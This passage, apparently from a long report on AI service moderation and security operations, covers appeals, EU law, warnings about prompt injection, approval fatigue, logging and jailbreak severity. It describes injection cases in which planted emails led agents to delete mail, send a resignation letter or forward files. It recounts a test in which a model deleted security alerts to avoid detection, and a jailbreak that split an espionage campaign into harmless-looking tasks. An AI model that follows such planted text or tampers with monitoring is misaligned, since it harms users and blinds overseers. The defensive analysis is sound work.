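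Anthropic lets banned users appeal through an online form. Developers who keep getting a refusal for reasoning extraction after changing the prompt can contact support with the request's code. As mentioned earlier, 52,000 appeals in half a year led to 1,700 reversals, or about 3%. OpenAI's help page on appeals gives no reversal figures and no deadline for a decision.

The reversal rate depends on who appeals and how well reviewers recognise mistakes, so a rate of 3% doesn't mean that 97% of bans are correct. Suppose a service bans 100,000 accounts and 5,000 of the bans are mistakes. If 40% of the innocent users and 20% of the correctly banned users appeal, it receives 21,000 appeals, including 2,000 from innocent users. If reviewers recognise only 35% of those, they reverse 700 bans, or about 3% of appeals. A service with the same number of bans and the same appeal rates, but only 1,750 mistaken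 bans and perfect reviewers, would also reverse 700 and report almost the same rate.

To tell these services apart, someone would have to review a random sample of bans, including unappealed ones, without seeing the original decision. Anthropic could also publish how many of its appeals came from people banned for misuse and how many from people banned for other reasons, such as using the service from an unsupported country.

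Careful review doesn't take many people at this scale. Spending ten minutes on each of 52,000 appeals would take about 8,700 hours, or roughly nine people working full-time for six months. Attackers could add to this work by appealing every ban, so a service might let users appeal each decision once and reopen the case only if they have new evidence.

### Duties under EU law

The law sometimes limits companies' choices about notices and appeals. The table shows how the main EU rules probably apply to an AI service, although much of this is untested in court.

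| Rule | What it requires | One refused request | Closed account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | A statement of reasons | Probably doesn't apply | Applies if the service counts as a host |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Limits on fully automated decisions, usually with a right to human review | Rarely applies | May apply if the effect is serious |
| GDPR, Article 15 | An explanation of such a decision, on request | Rarely applies | May apply if the effect is serious |
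| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of decisions based on certain high-risk systems | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |

**Statements of reasons.** Article 17 of the Digital Services Act covers companies that host information for their users. A host must give reasons when it restricts a user's content, or suspends or closes an account, because it considers the content illegal or contrary to its terms. The statement has to include:

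- what the company restricted and, where relevant, for how long
- the facts it relied on
- any use of automated tools to find the content or make the decision
- the law or contract term that it applied, and why
- the ways to challenge the decision

OpenAI's older "multiple flags" notice would fall well short of this requirement if it accompanied a suspension. The reasons must be as precise as reasonably possible in the circumstances, which gives a company some room to protect its detector. The article exempts deceptive bulk advertising, so a host can remove such spam without giving reasons, but it has no general exception for suspected attackers.

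Lawmakers wrote the Act mainly for services such as social networks, marketplaces and web hosts. It defines hosting as storing information that a user provides, at the user's request. A chat service that saves conversations for its users arguably does this. A refusal is still hard to fit into Article 17, because the service has declined to write something new, not hidden or deleted anything the user wrote. Closing an account fits much better, since the article mentions it explicitly.

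The duty applies only if the host knows how to contact the user. When OpenAI blocks one of a developer's users by safety identifier, it may know that person only as a code. Only the developer can then explain the block to the user, which is a good reason for a provider to send the developer enough information to do so.

The Act gives users a stronger right to appeal against decisions by online platforms, which are hosts that also spread users' information to the public. Platforms must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision and may not let software alone decide the outcome, though small companies are generally exempt. Because a private chat doesn't spread information to the public, these duties probably apply to an AI company only for features such as a public gallery of users' work.

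Two judgments against the social network X show how these laws apply when a company conceals a restriction. Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, had posted about an EU proposal against child abuse material. X's automated system wrongly linked the post with child sexual exploitation, and X made his account harder for others to find without telling him.

In July 2024 Amsterdam's district court ruled for Mekić in both cases. It found that the Digital Services Act required X to give him a proper statement of reasons. It also treated the restriction as an automated decision that significantly affected him, partly because he used the account for his work, so X had to explain the decision under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

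Someone whose AI account silently got worse could make a similar argument, especially if they needed the account for their job. But X is plainly an online platform and had reduced the visibility of existing posts, so the reasoning under the Digital Services Act doesn't easily apply to a weaker answer in a private chat. The GDPR argument is more likely to succeed, because the GDPR applies whether or not a service hosts content.

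**Automated decisions.** Article 22 of the GDPR applies only if software makes the decision alone and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. One refused request will rarely be significant enough, but losing an account that someone needs to earn a living might be. The article doesn't apply if a member of staff properly reviews the evidence before a ban. A company that loses API access can't rely on it either, because the GDPR protects individuals.

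A provider may fall under the same rules if developers act on its flags. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it. If an app closed the account of every user a provider flagged, the app would be responsible for the closures, and the provider might be responsible for the flags.

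A mobile phone company refused a woman a contract that cost €10 a month because an automated check rated her credit as too poor. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the Court of Justice held that she was entitled to a clear account of how the system had used her data to reach its result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed list of every step would be enough. The court suggested that the company might explain how different data would have changed the result, which is close to what Arunkumar V's test measures.

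An explanation of this kind could help an attacker. Someone who reads "We would not have closed your account if you had sent fewer than six requests about malware" learns exactly where to stop. The court allowed for trade secrets, but a company that claims secrecy has to show the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the user's and decides how much the user may see. An AI company could use this procedure to keep a threshold from a suspected attacker, but it would have to reveal the threshold to the authority or court and defend the decision there.

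## Warning a user who is the target

In an indirect prompt injection, the user is usually the victim, as the finance analyst was. If a service counted flags on planted text as strikes against the account, anyone who knew a person's email address could get that person suspended by emailing them planted instructions a few times, even if the victim never opened the emails. Google notes that such attacks may need no direct input from the user.

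The argument for secrecy is weaker here too, because the notice goes to the victim and the attacker usually can't see it. The victim can use the information, since they may have other emails from the same sender or may already have acted on a slanted summary.

### What the service can do

| Response | What happens | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drop the passage | The model reads the rest of the document | The detector may miss part of the instruction |
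| Leave out the document | The assistant works from the remaining material | The user may need that document |
| Warn the model | The model reads the text with a note that it may be hostile | The model may follow it anyway |
| Pause an action | The agent waits while the service checks further | Legitimate work takes longer |
| Ask for confirmation | The user approves or rejects the action | People approve without reading |
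| Warn the user | The user learns about the attempt | The warning alone doesn't stop the attack |
| Tell the administrator | The organisation can look for the same text elsewhere | This comes too late to protect the current request |

Hostile text can cause an assistant that only writes summaries to mislead its user, and removing the text removes most of that danger. An agent that can send or delete things also needs a check on its actions, in case the detector misses the text. In tests for its 2025 browser pilot, Anthropic planted an email that posed as an employer's request to delete messages for "mailbox hygiene", and Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. A pause before the deletion could have prevented this even if no detector noticed the email.

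If the assistant leaves out a document without saying so, the user will think the summary is complete. The missing document could be harmless, such as a company newsletter that quotes a planted instruction as a training example.

### What current assistants do

Gemini, Google's assistant, checks emails and files before using them. According to Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), Gemini gives no answer if every item contains malicious instructions, and leaves out the affected items if only some do. In the wording Google publishes for administrators, a user who gets no answer sees "A security risk was identified and blocked", and a user who gets a partial answer sees "Some content was excluded for security reasons". Neither notice identifies the email or file, so someone with 12 unread emails would have to guess which one to distrust. Users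 can report the email to Google as phishing or send feedback on the response.

Gemini also asks for confirmation before some risky actions. In Google's example, a user asks it to delete all of Saturday's events, and Gemini lists the three it found before deleting anything.

OpenAI's browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas asks before it sends an email or completes a purchase. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) shows what can go wrong without an effective check. In a test, a planted email got the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI advises people to read each confirmation request carefully and to avoid broad instructions such as "take whatever action is needed." Fortune (2025) describes a logged-out mode, in which the agent works without the user's account credentials,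 and a Watch Mode for sensitive sites. Logged-out mode limits the damage even if the user approves everything.

Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, scans web content with probes. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, the model receives a warning when the probes detect a likely attack, and may then check with the user before acting. A separate classifier compares each proposed action with the user's original request and blocks any that don't match. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* tells users to stop a task if Claude starts discussing unrelated topics or opening unexpected websites. It also makes users responsible for everything Claude does in the browser on their behalf, including purchases and messages, which is harsh for someone whose agent followed text they never saw.

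In Microsoft's scenario of the finance analyst, the firm's security team traces the link and the files involved and can block the tool or change permissions. Microsoft recommends training users to judge AI output critically, but its scenario doesn't include warning the analyst, who may already have passed the slanted summary to a colleague. If the team restricts the analyst's access while it investigates, it should tell the analyst that this is a precaution.

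Developers publish more about how often attacks succeed than about how often their detectors are right. Google gives no detection or false-alarm rate for Gemini's filters. In Anthropic's current browser test, attacks that reached Opus 4.5 succeeded 17.6% of the time without extra safeguards and 16.7% with probes. Against Opus 5, they succeeded 3.8% of the time without extra safeguards and never with newer probes and the action classifier. The drop from 17.6% to 3.8% came from the model itself, which suggests training contributed more than detection.

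Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that a similar check in its programming agent blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from employees' sessions. At that rate, an agent would be wrongly blocked about once in 300 harmless actions.

### Whether people heed warnings

The largest body of evidence comes from web browsers. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded what people did after more than 25 million security warnings in Firefox and Chrome. The table shows how often they continued to the website despite the warning.

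| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Browser can't verify the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Nearly all the malware and phishing warnings were correct, while identity warnings often result from a harmless but badly configured website, so the figures fit the idea that people learn which warnings to trust. The large difference between the browsers on identity warnings shows that design also matters. Firefox remembered when a user had accepted a site, but Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. Someone who heeded the warning for one site but visited another nine times despite it would have ignored 50% of warnings in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. The repetition may also have made Chrome users pay less attention.

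Requiring an extra click apparently didn't deter users much. Chrome required two clicks to get past a malware warning and Firefox only one, yet Chrome users continued more often.

Tests with AI agents are less encouraging. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers use the programming agent and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so adding human review to the classifier would have raised the share blocked to just 89.6%.

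Anthropic used these results to justify replacing approval requests with the classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose. Akhawe and Felt discuss an earlier laboratory study of browser warnings in which more than 40% of participants said the artificial setting had influenced them to continue. Real users might be more careful than Anthropic's testers, but they approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show how many dangerous requests users would catch.

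People were more alert in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In this experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or rejected each action, another relied on automatic review by a model, and a third wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of consequence. The group with standing rules blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, letting through 148 of 245. The published differences imply that the group that decided on each action blocked about 60%, and automatic review about 54%.

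Yan's participants may have done better than Anthropic's because their day was short and the requests described consequences in plain language. A programmer who sees "python3 setup.py" can't tell what the script will do. That example comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the action went ahead under automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request didn't give the user enough information to judge the action.

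### Why frequent requests lose their value

Habituation means that people respond less to a signal the more often they encounter it without consequences. If an agent asks for approval 50 times a day and one request in 10,000 is dangerous, the user will see a dangerous request about once every 200 days. By then, the user has approved thousands of harmless requests and has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless.

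Users can therefore catch more attacks when an agent asks them less often. Suppose an agent attempts 100 dangerous actions among many harmless ones. If it asks about every action and tired users reject 5% of the dangerous ones, they stop five. If it asks only about the riskiest tenth of its actions, which include 80 of the dangerous ones, and alert users reject 17% of those, they stop about 14. The rejection rates come from Anthropic's test, and the example assumes that people who see fewer requests stay as alert as people at the start of a session.

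Yan's results cast some doubt on that assumption. Standing rules reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but people stopped fewer unrequested actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the decisions came back to them later. They then approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through. Perhaps writing the rules gave them a false sense of security, though the experiment can't separate this from other differences between the groups.

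According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Perplexity and Anthropic both identify approval fatigue as a core weakness, and Microsoft argues for asking people to review only high-impact or uncertain actions. Google DeepMind expects attackers to exploit this fatigue. For example, a planted instruction could make an agent request approval for 30 harmless steps before a harmful one.

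Attackers can exploit actions that are exempt from confirmation. An email assistant might skip confirmation for messages to colleagues because they don't send data outside the company. But *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that an attacker could use such a message to ask a colleague to approve a sensitive action or ignore an alert. Even a careful user may miss data hidden in a reply as invisible characters, so the service has to remove those characters.

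When a user rejects an action, the service should also block other ways of achieving the same result. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents look for another route when a user denies a request. If a user refuses to let an agent email a file to a stranger, the service should also stop the agent from uploading the file to a public website. The study warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, since people may approve from habit or to meet a deadline. An assistant that learned from such approvals could stop asking for permission because the user had approved requests without reading them.

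### An email that asks for files

OpenAI gives the hypothetical example of an email that tells an agent to forward tax documents to an attacker. Suppose a user at a company asks an assistant to summarise 12 unread emails, and one of them contains this instruction. The service could respond as follows:

1. The detector flags the email before the model reads it.
2. The assistant summarises the other 11.
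3. The service shows the user a notice and alerts the administrator.
4. If the model had already read the email, the service stops it from sending files for the rest of the conversation, because the instruction could still influence later steps.

The notice might read:

> This summary covers 11 of your 12 unread emails. We left out one that arrived at 9:14 today from outside your organisation. Our automated system found what appears to be an instruction in it for the assistant to send your files to someone else. The assistant did not send anything. You haven't done anything wrong, and this doesn't affect your account. We recommend not replying to the email or following any request in it. You can view it as plain text, report it as phishing, or tell us if we made a mistake.

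The user needs to know which email to distrust, but the notice shouldn't repeat anything the attacker wrote.

| Detail to leave out | Reason |
| --- | --- |
| The attacker's link | The user might click it or copy it |
| The exact instruction | The notice may become part of the conversation, where the model could read the instruction again |
| The address for the files | The user might write to it, or the assistant might use it later |
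| The subject line and sender's display name | The attacker chose them and could have written "Security team: call this number" |
| The words that triggered the detector | They would help an attacker who saw the notice |

Google follows the same principle when Gemini replaces a dangerous link with the words "suspicious link removed". The security team can get the missing details from the log.

The service should check its records before telling the user that the assistant sent nothing. If files left the account, the user needs a different notice that lists them, says when they were sent and explains whom to contact. The service should show this notice even if the detector found the email only days later.

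### When the user planted the text

Suppose a user hides a request for exploit code in a document, uploads the document and asks for a summary. If the model follows the hidden request, he gets the code. If a detector intervenes, he can claim that he found the document online, and he learns from the warning that this version failed.

The service doesn't have to decide immediately whether the user or someone else wrote the text, because it should leave the text out and block the requested action either way. Google's notice that it has blocked a security risk covers both hostile documents and conversations that contain an injection, so it fits either case.

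The system does have to decide whether the user planted the instruction before it penalises anyone. One useful clue is who would gain from the instruction. An order to send the user's files to a stranger harms the user, while a request to show the user forbidden material may help them. Another clue is where the file came from. Suppose users planted 2% of all flagged documents. Suppose a planted document is also 12 times as likely as any other to come from a file the user created minutes earlier, and 30 times as likely to contain an instruction that benefits the user.

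| Evidence | Probability that the user planted the text |
| --- | --- |
| The flag alone | 2% |
| The user has just created the file | 20% |
| The instruction benefits the user | 38% |
| Both, if the clues are independent | 88% |

Even 88% is below the roughly 95% needed to suspend an account under the losses used earlier. An employee testing the company's own assistant would leave the same evidence, so the service should ask for an explanation before it acts against the account.

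These clues would not expose an employee who wants to leak files and pose as the victim. He could email himself from another account with an instruction for the assistant to forward the files, approve the confirmation request, and then report an attack. The instruction would appear to harm him, and his approval would be weak evidence that he planned the leak, because 86% of Anthropic's testers also approved a clearly dangerous command. The company can prevent this leak by requiring someone else to approve transfers of sensitive files to outside addresses. Investigators would have to link him to the account that sent the email to show that he planned it.

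## Logging, alerts and escalation

Investigators can link an employee to an email he planted only if the company kept records. Nobody will read most of these records, so a service also needs a way to decide which events a person should look at and which cases that person should escalate.

| Term | Meaning | In the case of the email that asks for files |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log entry | An automatic record of one event | The detector flagged the email at 9:14 |
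| Alert | A notice to the security team that an event needs a human look | The team hears about the email |
| Incident | Events that have done harm or are about to | The assistant sent the files |
| Escalation | Passing the case to someone with more authority or information | An analyst calls the company's lawyers |

US federal law defines an incident broadly enough to include any violation of an acceptable use policy. Under that definition, getting the company's chatbot to write a rude limerick could count as an incident. A security team needs a narrower working definition, or it will spend its time on trivial violations.

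A blocked attempt usually isn't an incident under the narrower definition, but it can still warrant an alert. If a detector blocks a planted instruction in one employee's inbox, the same email may be in 40 others. If it blocks a jailbreak from an accountant who has never tried anything similar, someone may have stolen the accountant's password. The attacker may also succeed on a later attempt.

### What a useful record contains

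Suppose a penetration tester asks for exploit code and the service passes the request to a weaker model. A useful log entry might look like this:

| Field | Example | Use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | 14:32:07 UTC | Matching the event with other records |
| Text checked | Typed message | Separating jailbreaks from planted instructions |
| Score and threshold | 0.86 and 0.80 | Seeing how close the decision was |
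| Detector version | 4.2 | Explaining why the same request passed last week |
| Action | Fallback | Reconstructing what the user received |
| Message shown | Notice 17 | Answering a complaint |
| Identifiers | Codes for the user, conversation and request | Finding related events |
| Later verdict | Cleared by a second check | Measuring false positives |

The log needs to include the detector version, which is easy to overlook. Retraining can change the same request's score from 0.86 to 0.55, so an analyst who compares scores across versions may mistake a change in the detector for a change in the user's behaviour. For an agent, the log also needs the tools it used and the results. Otherwise, the security team will know that the agent read a hostile email but not whether it sent anything.

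A service that logs only flagged requests can't find out what its detector misses. It could log the detector's score for every request, which takes little space, and the text of a small random sample. That sample will contain private conversations, so the service should restrict access to it and delete it after labelling.

Flagged text is harder to delete because investigators may need it months later. One compromise is to keep the classifier's score longer than the text. As of 2025, Anthropic's consumer rules allowed it to keep flagged conversations for up to two years and their scores for up to seven. A score alone can help show a pattern, but without the text nobody can check whether the classifier was right.

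Replacing names with codes reduces the exposure, but the codes can sometimes be traced back to people. For example, OpenAI accepts hashed email addresses as safety identifiers. Anyone who has a list of email addresses and knows the hashing method can hash the list and look for matches. A developer can prevent this by including a secret key in the hash calculation.

Zero-retention contracts restrict the provider more. When OpenAI stops a conversation because an agent may have misread its instructions, it normally explains what it found. But according to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, the company can't give a detailed explanation if the request used zero data retention. The customer then has to rely on its own records. If it kept none, it may know when the problem occurred but never find out what it was.

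Attackers can also use logs. In a test described in the safety document for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI asked the model to break into a simulated network without triggering too many alerts. The model triggered alerts, found a key in a log, used it to get into the system that stored the alerts, and deleted them. In another test, it recovered a password from log data sent across the network. A company should therefore keep passwords out of its logs and store the logs where the agent can't change them. If analysts use an AI assistant to read logs, the assistant will also read any instructions planted in them, so it needs the same protection as an assistant that reads email.

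### Blocked and detected attempts in Microsoft Defender

Microsoft's *Alerts for AI services* lists the alerts that Defender for Cloud sends to customers' security teams and gives each type a fixed severity. The table shows some of these alerts.

| Event | Severity |
| --- | --- |
| Someone probes the application for its instructions or abilities | Low |
| An application uses a tool in an unexpected way | Low |
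| Azure blocks a jailbreak | Medium |
| Azure detects a jailbreak but doesn't block it | Medium |
| A password or other credential appears in an answer | Medium |
| Someone sends the model instructions in invisible characters | High |
| The application gives a user a known phishing link | High |
| Someone connects through Tor, a network that hides users' addresses | High |

A jailbreak that Azure blocked and one it only detected have the same severity, but the team should usually look at the unblocked one first because the model may have answered it. Azure may have let it through because the developer turned blocking off or because the detector had low confidence. These causes call for different responses, since the developer can turn blocking back on, but a low-confidence detection may be a false positive.

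Microsoft doesn't explain how it chose the severity of each AI alert, but its general guidance for Defender for Cloud bases severity on confidence in the detection and in the malicious intent behind the activity. This may explain why a Tor connection ranks above a leaked password, but it makes severity a poor guide to how much damage an event could do. A company whose staff use Tor for legitimate research should lower that alert's priority, and one that lets agents make payments should raise the priority of unexpected tool use.

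Low-severity alerts can matter in combination. Suppose an assistant reads an email with invisible instructions at 10:02 and tries to use its file-sharing tool in an unusual way at 10:03. The first alert shows that someone attempted an attack, and the second suggests that the attempt worked. Microsoft Sentinel, which collects security records from across a company, can connect the AI activity with the links and files involved. The software has to allow for delays, because alerts from some sources take longer to appear. If it joins only alerts that arrive within a minute of each other, it may miss the connection between events that happened that close together.

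### An incident playbook

A playbook is a prepared list of steps for a particular kind of incident. Microsoft's March 2026 playbook covers attempts to manipulate AI assistants, with the finance analyst's slanted summary as its example. NIST, the US standards agency, revised its general advice in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (2025). NIST divides security work into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The table roughly matches these functions to Microsoft's five steps.

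| Microsoft's step | In the analyst's case | NIST function |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain visibility | Find out which AI tools staff use and which sensitive files are involved | Identify |
| Monitor prompt activity | Record how the tools handle sensitive data and look for odd behaviour | Detect |
| Secure access | Limit which tools and devices can reach internal files | Protect |
| Investigate and respond | Trace the link, the prompt and the files, then block the tool or change permissions | Respond |
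| Continuous oversight | Update the list of approved tools and train staff | Govern and identify |

NIST's earlier guidance described incident response as a cycle that a specialist team carried out after an attack. The 2025 edition treats it as part of running the whole organisation, with lessons from each incident applied to every function. The playbook fits this approach because three of its five steps involve work that a company should do before an incident.

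Microsoft's steps do not include recovery. The analyst's computer needs no repair, but the analyst may have put the slanted summary into a report that a manager used to sell shares. Recovery would mean finding everyone who received the summary and giving them a correct one, so the company needs a record of where the summary went as well as what the model read.

Microsoft is also too confident when it says that hidden instructions "cannot mislead summaries" after the second step. Filters miss some instructions, and the company in the example hadn't approved the summariser, so it may have had no control over how the tool built its prompts and no access to its logs. The company could still find the link in the analyst's email and test what the tool does with it.

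### How many people review takes

In the earlier example, the first classifier flagged 10,890 of one million requests, and a second check still flagged 1,310 of them. Suppose an analyst needs ten minutes for each case.

| | All first flags | Flags that survive the second check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases | 10,890 | 1,310 |
| Review time | 1,815 hours | About 218 hours |
| Real attacks among them | 900 | 810 |
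| Review time per real attack | 2 hours | 16 minutes |

If a million requests is one day's traffic, the service would need about 227 people working eight hours each to review every first flag, or about 27 to review only the flags that remain after the second check. The second check removes 9,580 flags, including 90 real attacks. Finding those 90 by hand would take almost 1,600 hours, or nearly 18 hours per attack. That might be worthwhile if the attackers want help making biological weapons, but not if they want free meals from a restaurant's chatbot.

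The service can sample the cases it doesn't otherwise review. If analysts read 500 of the 9,580, they will spend about 83 hours and find about five attacks on average. A sample this size is large enough to notice if the second classifier suddenly starts clearing many more attacks, but too small to measure a slight change.

Grouping flags saves more time. If the 1,310 surviving flags come from 350 accounts, and an analyst needs 15 minutes to review each account instead of ten minutes for each flag, the work takes about 88 hours. The analyst can also see whether an account's requests form a pattern. Planted instructions need a different grouping, because a hostile email sent to 40 employees should produce one case. A group should keep the severity of its most serious event, or an attacker could hide one dangerous request among 50 trivial ones.

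If the team is too small, a backlog builds up. Twenty analysts who each handle 36 cases a day will review 720 of the 1,310 that arrive each day, leaving 590 unreviewed. After a week, the backlog will be 4,130 cases, and if the team works in order of arrival, a new case will wait almost six days. Reviewing the most serious cases first avoids this delay for them, but some of the others may never be reviewed.

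### Alert fatigue among analysts

Security teams had too many alerts before AI services added more. Vectra AI, which sells detection software, surveyed 2,000 analysts in 2023. They reported that their teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and couldn't deal with 67% of them. Vectra had an interest in a high figure, and these were the analysts' own estimates, but even half as many alerts would be far more than a typical team could read carefully.

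Better detectors won't remove all of these alerts. In *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres and interviewed 21. Participants complained about false alarms, but said most came from events that the detector had recognised correctly and that had a legitimate explanation. An honest penetration tester's request for exploit code is one example. An analyst who has a list of approved tests can dismiss that alert in seconds instead of spending perhaps an hour on it.

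*NoDoze* (Hassan and colleagues, 2019) uses context to rank alerts, scoring each one by how unusual the chain of events around it is. In a test at a company with 191 computers, it ranked real attacks above false alarms, and the researchers estimated that a cutoff would remove 84% of false alarms and save analysts more than 90 hours a week. The test covered ordinary computer activity, such as programs opening files, so an AI service would have to show that the method also works on conversations, where a new topic would count as unusual even when it is harmless.

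Analysts probably also become less alert when almost everything they see is harmless, as the paid testers did when they approved dangerous commands late in a session. A team can check for this by adding test attacks to the queue and counting how many the analysts catch. If they catch nine in ten in the morning and six in ten by late afternoon, shorter shifts may help more than another detector.

### Notices from provider to developer

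A provider often sees a suspicious request first, but only the developer knows who sent it. When OpenAI issues a warning for a safety identifier or deactivates it, the developer can have the notice, called a safety enforcement notification, sent to its own investigation or support team. Without these notifications, the developer may first learn of the problem from a confused customer whose requests have started to return errors.

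OpenAI has published more detail about a related system that watches for agents that misinterpret their instructions. These alerts aren't accusations against the user, but a planted instruction could make an agent behave in ways that trigger one. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes the following steps for developers:

1. OpenAI sends a message to the developer's server with a code for the alert and no details.
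2. The developer's software checks the message's digital signature, so that an outsider can't send false alerts.
3. The software uses the code to fetch the alert from OpenAI.
4. The alert contains codes for the request and the response, which the developer uses to find the affected work in its own records.

The monitor runs alongside the agent, so the agent may finish an action before the monitor detects a problem. Stopping the conversation doesn't undo that action. An alert marked as paused shows that OpenAI registered a block, but the agent may not have stopped. Someone has to check whether the agent has already deleted files or sent money. OpenAI also advises developers not to retry a blocked task automatically, since the agent might repeat the mistake.

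A company that uses OpenAI's models both through the API and in ChatGPT has to set up alerts for each separately, and each API project needs its own connection. A team that connects only one project may wrongly assume the others have no problems because it receives no alerts from them. The alerts aren't a complete record, so they can't replace the company's own logs.

### Rating a newly discovered jailbreak

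Providers also need to rate the methods attackers use. A jailbreak that works for everyone is more urgent than one user's successful request, because thousands of people could use it. Anthropic is drafting a scale for this purpose, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, that runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor determines the level by adding up scores on four criteria.

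| Criterion | Low score | High score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can do the same | The output greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | The method works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding the method takes months of specialist work | The method is already public |

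If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however easy it is to find or use. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. The flaw became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else could. The same jailbreak would score zero today because ordinary scanners detect the flaw.

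Assessors can raise the calculated level, for example if no quick fix exists or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another, but they can't lower it. This is a sensible safeguard because a developer scoring a flaw in its own product has a reason to play it down. The developer could still choose low scores at the start, so an outside assessor would be a stronger safeguard.

The June dispute over Fable 5 shows how much depends on the first criterion, capability gain. If other models could do the same work, as Anthropic maintained, the gain was close to zero and the jailbreak was informational. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, describes a more serious incident. It cites reports that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had apparently extracted information useful for cyberattacks, and says the government acted after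 Anthropic didn't immediately fix the problem. A shared scale would have given the two sides the same questions to answer, but they could still have disagreed about what other tools can do.

Anthropic has promised a specific response only for the most severe class of jailbreak. It says it will begin deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms the severity. Its example of this class is a jailbreak that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks. Anthropic also said it was creating a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and that it would tell the US government about significant jailbreaks. It hasn't set deadlines for the lower levels, so a researcher who reports a CJS-2 jailbreak can't tell from the scale whether to expect a fix in a day or a month. The scale's four criteria don't include active use by attackers, although Anthropic's example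 does and such use would be a good reason to raise the level.

Anthropic has invited more companies to help draft the scale, which its website still called an early draft in late November 2026.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Some cases require a provider to contact people outside the company. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious activity that turned out to be an espionage campaign. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a few.

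The attackers told Claude it was working for a legitimate security firm on defensive tests, and split the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The evidence was in the overall pattern, including request rates no human tester could match.

During its ten-day investigation, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. Banning accounts early limits the damage but warns the attackers, who may open new accounts before investigators have found the old ones. Waiting would have let Anthropic learn more about the operation, but the group would have gone on breaking into computers. A provider that can see real victims has a strong reason to act early, because a victim warned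 on the second day can change passwords before the attackers use them.

The public learned of the campaign in November, about two months after Anthropic detected it. Some security researchers criticised the report because it contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses that organisations can search for in their own logs. Anthropic may have shared such details privately. But if the attackers had targeted an organisation without Anthropic's knowledge, that organisation couldn't use the public report to find out that it had been targeted.

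### When the law requires a report

Several laws set deadlines for reporting incidents. Most apply only after some harm has occurred, so a blocked jailbreak will rarely trigger any of them.

| Rule | What an organisation must report | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 33 | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after learning of it, where feasible |
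| EU NIS2 Directive | A significant incident at an organisation in a covered sector, such as energy or banking | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving one of the most advanced general-purpose models | Without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident involving a frontier model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

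If an email assistant sends employees' tax documents to an attacker, the company will probably have to report a breach under the GDPR. A provider that handles the data on the company's behalf must tell the company without undue delay. The 72-hour deadline for reporting starts when the company becomes aware of the breach, but a company that leaves the alert in a queue for six days will struggle to argue that it took reasonable care.

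The rules for AI developers concern much rarer events. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models gives signatories two to 15 days to make a first report, depending on the harm. California's definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. The 2025 espionage campaign happened before the California law took effect and probably fell below that threshold anyway. Developers therefore still decide whether to report many serious cases of misuse.

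### OpenAI's threshold for telling the police

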